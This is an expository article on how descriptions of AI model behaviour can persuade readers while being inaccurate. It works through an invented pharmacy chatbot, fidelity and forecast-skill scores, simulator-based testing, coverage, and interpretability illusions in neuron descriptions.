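# Persuasive but inaccurate descriptions of AI model behaviour and the illusion of understanding

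## What a behaviour description is

A behaviour description is a statement of what an AI model does over a range of inputs. Examples include the sentence "The chatbot refuses to give legal advice", a list of rules for a loan-scoring model, and a short program that reproduces the model's decisions. People write these descriptions because nobody can try every input a model might receive, and most people who deal with a model cannot see inside it. They generalise from some of what the model did, and the result may be wrong. A wrong description can read as well as a right one, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether it is accurate.

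### Black boxes, queries and samples

A black-box model is one that someone studies only by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a function f* from a set X of possible queries to a set Y of possible responses. Each query x returns a response y = f*(x), and all the evidence about the model is a list of such pairs (x, y). A query can be a chat message or a row of numbers. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the auditor sends 25 clinical variables for a stroke patient and gets back one number, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a bad outcome. Liu and Yang point out that commercial models can often be accessed only through queries.

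Geng and colleagues assume that the same query always produces the same response. This is often untrue of chat models, because they usually generate words partly at random. A description of a chat model is therefore a claim about what it tends to do.

Whether a model is a black box depends on the investigator's access to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can obtain. The typical model owner has white-box access, which includes the weights (the numbers set during training) and the training data. A company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, and an outside regulator has black-box access to inputs and outputs only. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access the same way, but uses grey-box access to mean a partial view of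 the model's inner workings, such as neuron activations. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses "black box" in another sense, for any model whose reasoning humans cannot understand, so a neural network with public weights would still count. The access sense matters more for behaviour descriptions because it determines what evidence the writer had.

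Getting from a list of pairs to a general statement is an old problem that computer scientists call inductive inference. No finite list can settle which general statement is correct. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a set of test functions for people who build automatic describers, gives the example of a function that returns the capital of any country, unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". Someone who tries only Japan and Mexico will write "it returns the capital", and won't see the mistake unless they try a country like Peru.

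### The pharmacy assistant

In a similar, invented case, a pharmacy's website has a chat assistant that declines every message that mentions a child, whatever the topic, and answers all others. An analyst who doesn't know this looks at a few refusals, all of them to parents who asked how much of a medicine to give, and writes, "It declines questions about medicine doses."

Readers find the sentence sensible, since a cautious company might well want to leave dosing to a pharmacist. It is wrong in both directions.

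| Message | What the assistant does | Prediction from the analyst's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can I give my child? | declines | declines |
| How much ibuprofen can I take? | answers | declines |
| Which sun cream suits a child? | declines | answers |
| When do you close on Sunday? | answers | answers |

An adult who asks about their own dose gets an answer, and a parent who asks about sun cream gets a refusal. But the sentence is right about the first and last rows, so a reader who tries it only on a parent's dose question and on opening hours will be reassured. How often the sentence is right overall (its fidelity) depends on the mix of messages.

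Many other statements fit the same refusals, including "It declines messages that mention a child" and "It declines everything". The analyst could not have distinguished between them, because the sample contained no message that the assistant had answered. Guidotti and colleagues ask whether the investigator can query the black box at will or must work from a fixed set of records. Geng and colleagues build a setting for each case. In one, the observer receives randomly drawn queries with their responses and must state a hypothesis. In the other, the observer starts from such a list and then works in rounds. In each round, the observer can make a new query, guess the response to a query and have the black box confirm or reject the guess, or stop and conclude. The analyst had less than either observer, with only a handful of records, all of them refusals. A single question from an adult about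 their own dose would have shown the analyst's description to be false.

Testing the sentence properly requires held-out inputs, meaning inputs that nobody used in writing it. The original refusals are useless for this because the analyst chose the wording to fit them. The tester also needs something to compare. Geng and colleagues distinguish between comparing two black boxes by their descriptions in words and comparing their responses to the same queries. The first method only works for someone who already has a correct statement of the rule. An outsider with a commercial model doesn't have one, and so has to compare responses.

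### Four forms, and how each yields a prediction

In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) use one language model to write prose summaries of another's strengths and weaknesses. The summarising model reads a batch of questions with the other model's answers, drafts a summary, moves on to the next batch, and merges the drafts when the text grows too long. A finished card has around ten entries. According to one entry on high-school physics, a Llama 3 model has a solid understanding of Newton's laws but misidentifies action-reaction pairs. Yang and colleagues see such cards as a middle way between a single benchmark score, which gives little sense of what a model is good or bad at, and raw outputs, which become too long for people to take in.

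A prose description can't be run like code, so a person or language model has to read it and predict the described model's outputs. This reader is the simulator. Given the description "It declines questions about medicine doses" and a new message, for example, the simulator predicts how the assistant will respond. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a human version called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation, have no access to the model, and try to reproduce its decision. Studies with people are expensive, and Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, trace how researchers came to use language models instead. Schwettmann and colleagues use a multiple-choice version. A language model reads a description and three input-output pairs, one from the described function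 and two from other functions, and picks the pair that fits the description.

Simulators have to fill gaps. The analyst's sentence doesn't mention sun cream, so the prediction "answers" in the table depends on the simulator's assumption that an assistant which declines one sort of question will answer the rest. Two careful simulators could also disagree about whether "Can I take these tablets with alcohol?" is a question about doses, and so make different predictions from the same sentence.

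If-then rules close some of these gaps. Guidotti and colleagues give the usual form as "if condition₁ ∧ condition₂ then outcome", where ∧ means "and". The analyst's rule would be "if the message asks about a medicine dose, then the assistant declines; otherwise it answers". To write the rule this way, the analyst must state what the assistant does in all other cases. With several rules, one input can satisfy two that give opposite outcomes. A common fix is to put the rules in order and apply the first that matches. A computer can check a condition such as "age is at least 75 and atrial fibrillation is present" without anyone's judgement, but a person or another program must decide whether a message "asks about a medicine dose", so applying that kind of rule still requires a simulator.

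Code leaves nothing to the reader. The analyst's claim might become:

```python
def predict(message):
    text = message.lower()
    if "dose" in text or "how much" in text:
        return "declines"
    return "answers"
```

Anyone can run this program on a thousand messages and get the same predictions each time. But some of those predictions may be ones the analyst never intended. For example, the program returns "declines" for "How much is the sun cream?" and "answers" for "Can I take two of these tablets?" A mathematical formula works the same way. The descriptions that Liu and Yang's auditor must supply include a formula with a starting value, a weight for each clinical variable, terms of the form β·max(x − k, 0) that are zero until a variable x passes a threshold k, and products of pairs of variables. Given a patient's values, the formula produces a predicted log-odds that can be compared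 with the real model's.

The last form is a set of chosen examples, such as a few messages with the assistant's response to each, from which readers work out the pattern themselves. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, uses the word prototypes for samples that represent a whole dataset or class, and notes that people mostly select them without reference to the model. Prototypes chosen that way describe the data. To describe a model, the examples must include its outputs and be chosen with its behaviour in mind. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers Bayesian teaching, a method whose developers judge a choice of examples by whether it helps people predict which of two classes the model will pick. Examples need a simulator even more than prose does, because the reader has to work out the rule as well as apply it.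 A reader who saw only the analyst's refusals would quite likely write the same sentence as the analyst.

### Explanations of single answers and of mechanism

An explanation of a single answer is easy to mistake for a behaviour description. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) distinguishes between global and local explanations. A global explanation of a model f is a simple model that approximates f well over a relevant region of inputs, such as all the inputs on which people are meant to use f. A local explanation has to approximate f only on inputs within some distance r of one input x*. A behaviour description is a global claim in this sense, and its scope is the region over which it is supposed to hold.

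The pharmacy analyst's mistake seems understandable in these terms. The assistant refused to answer a parent's question about ibuprofen. The explanation "It declined because this was a question about a dose" seems to hold under small changes, since the assistant still declines when the drug is paracetamol or the child is six instead of four. But all of these similar messages mention a child. The analyst took an explanation that held for a few similar messages and applied it to all messages.

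The other neighbour is an account of internal mechanism, which explains how the model produces its outputs. The form of a statement does not show whether it describes behaviour or mechanism. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), for example, uses a language model to write Python programs that each imitate one attention head, a component that governs which other words in a text the model draws on as it processes each word. This required the researchers to extract attention patterns from inside the model. Inputs and outputs alone cannot show which mechanism is at work. The pharmacy assistant might decline messages about children because its hidden instructions tell it to, because a keyword filter sits in front of it, or because of something in its training. In each case, a customer would see the same refusals, and the description "It declines every message that mentions a child"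 would be correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Yang and colleagues use the same word for how well a report card captures what a model can do, and only their usage is about behaviour.

### Who relies on a description, and for what

The failure occurs when a reader finds a description convincing, stops testing it, and relies on predictions that turn out to be wrong. This can happen without anyone lying, because the analyst may believe the description too. Once readers are convinced, they see no reason to send the model the messages that would expose the error.

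The effect of a behaviour description depends on who reads it. A user mostly uses it to decide whether to ask the assistant at all. An adult customer who has read the analyst's sentence will not ask about their own dose, and so misses an answer the assistant would have given.

The pharmacy has more at stake because it decides whether to adopt the system, which tasks to give it and where to put human staff. The EU's AI Act calls it a deployer, which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Managers who trust the sentence will conclude that the chatbot never gives customers dosing advice, so they won't have a pharmacist check for it. In fact, the chatbot gives dosing advice to everyone who asks about a dose without mentioning a child. For high-risk systems, a legal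 category that may or may not include a pharmacy chatbot, the European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions covering the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance. This information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A deployer can tell whether it is concise and clear by reading it, but has to query the system to find out whether it is correct.

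Auditors decide what to test and whether to sign off. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should have at least black-box access, because it lets them choose their own inputs, including situations that have not yet come up in use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that they need more than this. Either way, an auditor can run only a limited number of queries, and a description of the model's behaviour influences which ones they choose. An auditor who believes that the assistant declines dose questions has little reason to check whether its dosing advice is accurate.

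A regulator has to decide whether to accept a provider's description of a model or examine the model itself. EU law lets the European Commission examine general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the Commission's summary of *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Using those powers takes time and staff, so a description that reads well gives the regulator a reason to examine a different model instead.

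## Fidelity of a description to the model's behaviour

Fidelity is a number for how often a description is right about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, a study of explanations that lead people to trust models they shouldn't, give a definition that works for any description from which someone can draw predictions:

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) = 𝔼ₚ₍ₓ₎[ℓ(E(x), B(x))]

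B is the black-box model, and B(x) is its output for an input x, such as the pharmacy assistant's response to one message. E is the description, and E(x) is the output that a person or program using the description would predict for x. The loss ℓ sets a penalty for each mismatch. The simplest loss, the 0-1 loss, is 0 if the prediction matches the output and 1 if it doesn't. The input distribution p(x) gives the probability of each input, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs drawn from this distribution. With the 0-1 loss, L is the share of inputs on which the description and the model disagree, and fidelity is the share on which they agree.

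In practice, a tester samples held-out inputs from p(x) and counts the matches. The result applies only to that mix of inputs.

Chat models' outputs are partly random, which limits how accurately any description can predict a single response. If an assistant declines a certain message seven times in ten, the best prediction is that it will decline, which will be wrong three times in ten. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimated this limit for two language models. Each model answered a question and explained its answer, and other language models then used the explanation to predict its answers to similar questions. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation and 100% is perfect prediction, the explanations reached 35.6% for Qwen3-32B and 34.9% for gemma-3-27B-it. A predictor that always knew each model's most likely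 answer would have reached 77.8% and 91.0%, respectively. Randomness therefore explains well under half of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

### Agreement when refusals are rare

Suppose the pharmacy collects 1,000 messages from customers. Of these, 100 mention a child, and the assistant declines all 100. Eighty of the 1,000 messages ask about a dose, and 40 of those 80 also mention a child. Suppose a reader uses the analyst's sentence, "It declines questions about medicine doses", to predict which messages the assistant declines, and assumes that it answers everything else. The results are as follows.

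| | Assistant declines | Assistant answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence predicts "declines" | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Sentence predicts "answers" | 60 | 860 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prediction matches the response on 40 + 860 = 900 messages, so fidelity is 90%. Precision is the share of predicted refusals that happen, 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of actual refusals that were predicted, 40 out of 100, or 40%.

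A manager who hears that the description is 90% accurate probably won't guess that it misses most of the refusals. The rule "It never declines" also scores 90%, because it is right about the 900 answered messages and wrong about the 100 refusals, yet it contains no information about when the assistant declines. In both cases, nearly all of the agreement comes from ordinary messages, such as questions about opening hours, which people could predict the assistant would answer without reading a description.

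Weather forecasters faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the figures. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. Of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that Finley could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were right, and he missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. The overall percentage didn't show that his forecasts were still useful, since someone who heard one of his warnings had much better reason to expect a tornado than someone who didn't.

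People often write descriptions of a model's behaviour because they care about something rare, such as refusals or dangerous advice. If a model gives dangerous advice in one reply out of a thousand, a description that leaves this out can still have a fidelity of 99.9%. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the frequency of the behaviour and the score from always predicting the most common outcome.

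### Scores that correct for rarity

Several standard scores for yes/no forecasts such as Finley's give little or no credit for easy cases. They all use the same four counts, which in the pharmacy table are 40 hits (refusals that the sentence predicts), 40 false alarms (predicted refusals that don't happen), 60 misses (refusals that the sentence doesn't predict) and 860 correct predictions of an answer.

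| Score | Calculation | Analyst's sentence | "It never declines" | "It declines everything" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | correct predictions ÷ all messages | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Threat score | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gilbert score | threat score with chance hits subtracted from top and bottom | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce score | share of refusals predicted − share of answered messages wrongly predicted as refusals | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
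| Heidke score | (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

The threat score ignores the 860 easy messages, but it still gives "It declines everything" a score above zero, because a rule that always predicts a refusal hits every real one. The Gilbert score reduces that score to zero by subtracting the hits expected by chance. On average, 80 random predictions of refusal would produce 80 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 8 hits, so the analyst's sentence gets credit for 32 hits instead of 40. The Heidke score applies the same correction to overall agreement. Random predictions in the analyst's proportions would agree with the assistant 83.6% of the time, and the analyst's sentence closes 39% of the gap between that figure and perfect agreement.

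The Peirce score treats the two kinds of message separately, so each miss lowers it by 1/100 and each false alarm by only 1/900. A describer could therefore raise the score by predicting too many refusals, as long as each extra hit came with fewer than nine extra false alarms. CAWCR notes that when events are rare, the score approaches the hit rate, or recall. False alarms lower the threat and Gilbert scores more than they lower the Peirce score.

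Which error matters more depends on how the description is used. A false alarm here means the assistant gives dosing advice when the managers believe it declines, and a miss means a parent who asks about sun cream gets an unexpected refusal. The managers would presumably worry more about false alarms. A single score combines the two errors in a fixed proportion that may not suit the managers, so the four counts are worth publishing alongside it.

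Rare behaviours also make the estimates less certain. With 1,000 messages, the 90% agreement has a margin of error of about two percentage points (at the 95% confidence level). Recall depends on only 100 refusals, so its margin is nearly ten points. Testers can deal with this by including more of the rare cases than would turn up naturally. Similarly, for language models that classify texts, Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the described model gets wrong, because these show more about that particular model. In a pharmacy test with equal numbers of refused and answered messages, the analyst's sentence would score about 68% and "It never declines" would score 50%. Because this mix is artificial, the tester should not present these figures as the rate that customers will see.

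### From a sentence to a score

To fill in the table, someone must first decide what the analyst's sentence predicts for each of the 1,000 messages. A computer can do this if the description is written in code, but for prose the tester has to choose a simulator, give it instructions, and collect its prediction for each held-out input before it sees what the model did. A grader then sorts the model's actual responses into the same categories as the predictions.

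Some replies are hard to grade. If the assistant says, "I can't advise on doses, but the leaflet gives a maximum of six tablets a day," one grader will count this as a refusal and another as an answer. The tester needs to decide how to grade such cases before making any comparisons, because otherwise it is easy to choose whichever reading makes the description look better.

Explanations are even harder to test when the model's output is free text. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that summarises documents and explains that named entities, such as people and places, are important. Many different summaries would fit that explanation, so a reader who tries to predict the summary will almost never match the model's wording, even if the explanation is accurate. The paper suggests showing the reader the real summary among fake ones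 that leave out the names, and asking which came from the model. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reader instead infers a set of outputs that the model might produce, and the prediction counts as correct if the real output is in the set.

People who predict a model's answers from its explanations need rules for doing so. Chen and colleagues tested explanations by having people predict the model's answers to related questions, and found that people disagreed about what an explanation implied. In one case, a model explained that monkeys don't outlive humans by comparing their average lifespans. Some readers thought they could use this to predict how the model would answer whether turtles outlive sharks, since it would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation gave no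 lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore asked readers to judge only whether the explanation, together with common knowledge, entails a particular answer, and to record that no prediction is possible if it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues used only people who had passed a qualification exam and had three of them judge each question, but the judges still disagreed. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which uses the same formula as the Heidke score but compares two raters; 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.504 on yes/no questions that needed several facts to answer, and only 0.265 on a task where the model picks the better of two replies to an online post. GPT-4 agreed with the human readers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.486 and 0.296), while an older GPT-3 model did much worse (0.339 and 0.058). On the second task, GPT-4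 was a good substitute for a person mainly because people agreed so little with each other.

Later work is less encouraging about using language models in place of people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers and a language model made predictions on the same yes/no questions, and the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. The volunteers had to guess even when they had no idea, which probably lowered the match.

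The choice of simulator can change the score by several points. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, five language models were given the same kind of explanations, and their accuracy ranged from 76.9% to 84.2%. The two most accurate simulators were tested on a smaller set of questions, so the comparison is not exact. The simulators agreed much more closely on how to rank the 18 described models by how much their explanations helped, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This suggests that one simulator is often enough to identify the better of two descriptions, but that a fidelity score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator was used.

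Even rankings can be unreliable when the simulator is weak. Poché and colleagues found that three of their simulators agreed on about 85% of predictions and benefited slightly from explanations, while a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern. They also found that explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the described model, instead of just to classify the text, generally lowered its score. They recommend using several simulators and reporting results for each. Researchers should also publish the instructions, because one change to them changed the scores.

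Comparing simulators also helps to locate the source of a wrong prediction. If only one of five simulators is wrong, the problem probably lies with that simulator. If all five are wrong, the explanation is a more likely cause, although the model may also have given an unusual answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the share of cases in which an explanation led all five to the wrong prediction ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. It is harder to spot when a description scores well because of the simulator's own skill, a possibility that Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn about in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

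### Vague wording and coverage

Some descriptions avoid low scores because it is unclear what they predict. Suppose the analyst had written, "The assistant is usually cautious." Declining a question about ibuprofen would fit this description, and so would answering it and advising the customer to check with a pharmacist. If the assistant gave a dose with no warning, the analyst could point to the word "usually". No single response can show that the description is wrong, and a reader may take this as a sign that it is right.

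The wording has two problems. "Cautious" doesn't specify a response, which the analyst could fix by naming one, such as declining or telling the customer to see a pharmacist. "Usually" allows for any exception, but replacing it with a number would make the claim testable across many messages. For example, the pharmacy's sample contradicts "It declines at least 80% of dose questions", because the assistant declined only 40 of 80.

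A poorly designed scoring rule can reward vague descriptions. If a reader of "usually cautious" lists every response that would fit, the list will include almost anything the assistant might write, so the real response will nearly always be on it. Limpijankit and colleagues prevent this by counting an input only if the explanation narrows the possible outputs to a set much smaller than the full range, so an explanation that allows every output gets no credit.

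An explanation may not imply any particular output for a given input. The natural way to handle such cases is to record them, as Chen and colleagues do by letting a reader answer ⊥ instead of predicting an output. Coverage is the share of test inputs for which the reader predicts an output. It differs from scope, which is the range of inputs a description is claimed to hold for. The description "usually cautious" has zero coverage even if someone claims it holds for every message the assistant will ever get, because it doesn't imply a particular output for any of them.

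Testers should report coverage separately from accuracy, because a description's measured accuracy depends on how they score the cases the description doesn't address. The effect can be large, as with the pharmacy's 1,000 messages.

| Description | Coverage | Correct where it gives a prediction | Correct overall, with silence counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It declines dose questions that mention a child" (silent on the rest) | 4% | 100% | 4% |
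| "It declines dose questions" (silent on the rest) | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| "It declines dose questions and answers all others" | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| "It is usually cautious" | 0% | no predictions | 0% |

The second and third descriptions differ only in what they imply about the other 920 messages, yet a tester could report 50% for one and 90% for the other. The first description is perfectly accurate but almost useless as a guide to the assistant's general behaviour. If descriptions were scored on accuracy alone, a writer could always get a high score by saying less.

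Hong and Roth report all three quantities. Overall accuracy is coverage (which they call the guess rate) multiplied by accuracy on the questions where the simulator was willing to guess. In one of their tests, the simulator GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-3.5 had written. Without GPT-4's explanation, it guessed on 59.1% of questions and was right on 82.6% of those, for an overall accuracy of 48.8%. With the explanation, it guessed on 79.9% and was right on 86.8%, for an overall accuracy of 69.3%. Someone who saw only the overall figures would conclude that the explanation had made the predictions far more accurate. But if accuracy on the guessed questions had stayed at 82.6%, the overall figure would still have risen to 66%. Most of the gain came from the simulator's greater willingness to guess. (In several rows of their results for a weaker simulator, the three figures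 don't satisfy the multiplication, so at least one figure in those rows must be wrong.)

Low coverage is common even when testers try to avoid it. Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions that each explanation was likely to settle. On the yes/no task, readers could make a prediction for only 58.7% of the questions, and about 80% of those predictions were right, which gives roughly 47 correct predictions per 100 questions. Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the settled questions were, since a description might yield predictions for many inputs that are nearly the same. Variety had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a description that applies to many kinds of input is about as likely to be right as one that applies to few.

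### High fidelity to a network, poor predictions of the world

Many models output a number instead of a category, and for these a near miss should cost less than a wild one. The usual choice of loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the output. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses it to measure how well a simple formula can stand in for a neural network. Eshbaugh presented *Faithful to What?* at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The formula is a linear surrogate, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen to imitate the network's outputs as closely as possible. If f is the network and g is the best such surrogate, the linearity score is

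λ(f) = R²(f, g) = 1 − 𝔼[(f(x) − g(x))²] ÷ Var(f(x))

The numerator is the average squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. Var(f(x)), the variance, measures how much the network's outputs spread around their average. A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly. A surrogate that always gave the network's average output would score 0.

Eshbaugh trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs and found a linearity score of 0.92. By this measure, the linear surrogate described the network very well. Eshbaugh then compared three models' predictions with the real costs, again using R². The network scored 0.87. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, so the network had learned something useful that a linear formula could not express. The surrogate scored only 0.67, worse than the ordinary linear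 model, even though both were linear formulas.

The ordinary model was fitted to the actual costs, while the surrogate was fitted to the network's predictions and so copied some of the network's mistakes. Because the surrogate was linear, it also left out the non-linear part of the network's behaviour, which gave the network its advantage over simpler models. An insurer therefore could not learn from the surrogate why the network was worth using.

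The size of the gap calls for some caution because Eshbaugh gives single figures for this dataset, without error ranges. If all the scores come from the same data, the algebra of linear fitting also implies that most of the network's remaining error was linear in the inputs. That would be odd for a well-trained network, since a simple correction could have removed it. Whatever the exact figures, fidelity compares a description with the model, while accuracy compares a prediction with the world. The pharmacy's managers could have a perfect description of when the assistant answers dose questions and still not know whether the doses it gives are safe.

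## Descriptions that hold only on the inputs they came from

The analyst's sentence "It declines questions about medicine doses" was correct for 90% of the pharmacy's 1,000 messages, but that figure depends on what the customers happened to ask.

| Kind of message | Number in 1,000 | Is the sentence right? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about a child's dose | 40 | yes |
| Asks about an adult's dose | 40 | no |
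| Mentions a child, but not a dose | 60 | no |
| Mentions neither | 860 | yes |

The sentence is right for 40% of the 100 messages that mention a child and 96% of the other 900. Suppose a flu outbreak brings in more dose questions, so that out of 1,000 messages, 150 ask about a child's dose, 150 ask about an adult's, 60 others mention a child and 640 do neither. Fidelity falls to 79%, even though neither the assistant nor the sentence has changed.

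In general, if inputs of kind k make up a share wₖ of the total, and the description is right about a share Fₖ of them, then

fidelity = Σ wₖFₖ

The shares wₖ depend on the users, so they can change from one week or customer base to the next. Testing only some kinds of input also leaves Fₖ unknown for the others. If the analyst tested the sentence only on questions about children's doses, it would score 100%. But those questions are 4% of the pharmacy's messages, so this score is consistent with any overall fidelity from 4% to 100%.

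A description's claimed scope is often much wider than its tested scope, the range over which tests have shown that it holds. For example, the analyst's sentence is worded to cover everyone, but all the evidence for it came from parents.

A description can fail beyond the inputs it came from for several reasons. The writer may have based it on striking examples. The tester may have drawn the test inputs from the same source as the writer, so even held-out inputs have the same gaps. Or the description may be right about most inputs but leave out a small region where the model behaves differently, an omission that hardly affects its average score.

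### Why studies of neurons are relevant

Much of the evidence comes from attempts to describe single neurons. When a language model processes a text, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this number is above some threshold. They run many texts through the model, record the activations, and write a description of what the neuron responds to, such as "fires on days of the week".

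Recording activations requires access to the inside of the model. But once the researchers have the recordings, they are in the same position as the pharmacy analyst, who has a list of inputs and outputs and must state a general rule. Schwettmann and colleagues point out that several automatic methods treat single neurons as black boxes in this way.

Developers train chat assistants to behave in ways that people can describe, but nothing in training requires a neuron to correspond to an idea that has a name. Neuron descriptions therefore probably fail more often than descriptions of chatbots, so the error rates below shouldn't be applied to chatbots. Descriptions of chatbots do fail in the same ways, though, because these failures come from how people choose examples and tests.

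### Striking examples

Researchers usually describe a neuron by looking at the inputs that make it fire most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections of text: questions from the website Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and online novels.

The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. A reader who saw only these questions would have concluded that the neuron had something to do with song titles. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences were about events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A description based on any one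 of these collections fits that collection well but is no use for the other two.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set had anything in common. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
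|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest score on a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The most worrying result, in the middle row, is that a random mixture's top sentences looked just as meaningful as a real neuron's. A random mixture adds up all the neurons' activations with arbitrary weights, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron detects that pattern.

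Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the way BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that score highest on almost any measure tend to resemble each other. The four collections also differ so much that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activations. Each collection therefore supplies its own cluster of similar sentences, and the annotators describe whichever cluster they see. The annotators also contributed to the effect, because some reported patterns more readily than others. Their individual rates ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set of activations.

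Some of the patterns in what the neurons responded to held in all four collections. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once, so the shared trends are real. But someone who studied only one collection would have found more than ten times as many trends as held in all four, and could not have told which ones would hold in the others.

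The pharmacy analyst made a similar mistake by looking only at refusals. One remedy is to include weak and moderate cases. *DECODE* (2026), a study of where automatic descriptions go wrong, divides the examples that activate a unit into four bands by strength and takes five from each. This gives a fuller picture of the unit's behaviour, but all the examples still come from one body of text, so it wouldn't have solved the problem with neuron 221. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends testing a description on other bodies of text.

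### Tests that share the source's gaps

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, then measuring the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Five excerpts contained the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were random.

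Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions sampled from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence containing each, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron did fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

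The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired (recall). For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when the same descriptions were paired with random neurons. Across the 300 descriptions, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so the original score did not help in choosing among these top-scoring descriptions. All 300 had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

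Both sets of results can be correct, because they come from different inputs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts will all contain "2000", so the description will predict them perfectly. It can only lose marks if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a proportion p of excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is

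1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the mistake about 199 times out of 200. Huang and colleagues' test would include "2001" in about half of its sentences, so it would give the description a precision of 50%.

Their figures also depend on the mix of inputs they used. They gave rare and common members of a category similar weight, so the 64% precision doesn't measure how often the descriptions would be right in ordinary text. It is better evidence of whether the stated category is right, though the wording of some descriptions made even that hard to judge. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count.

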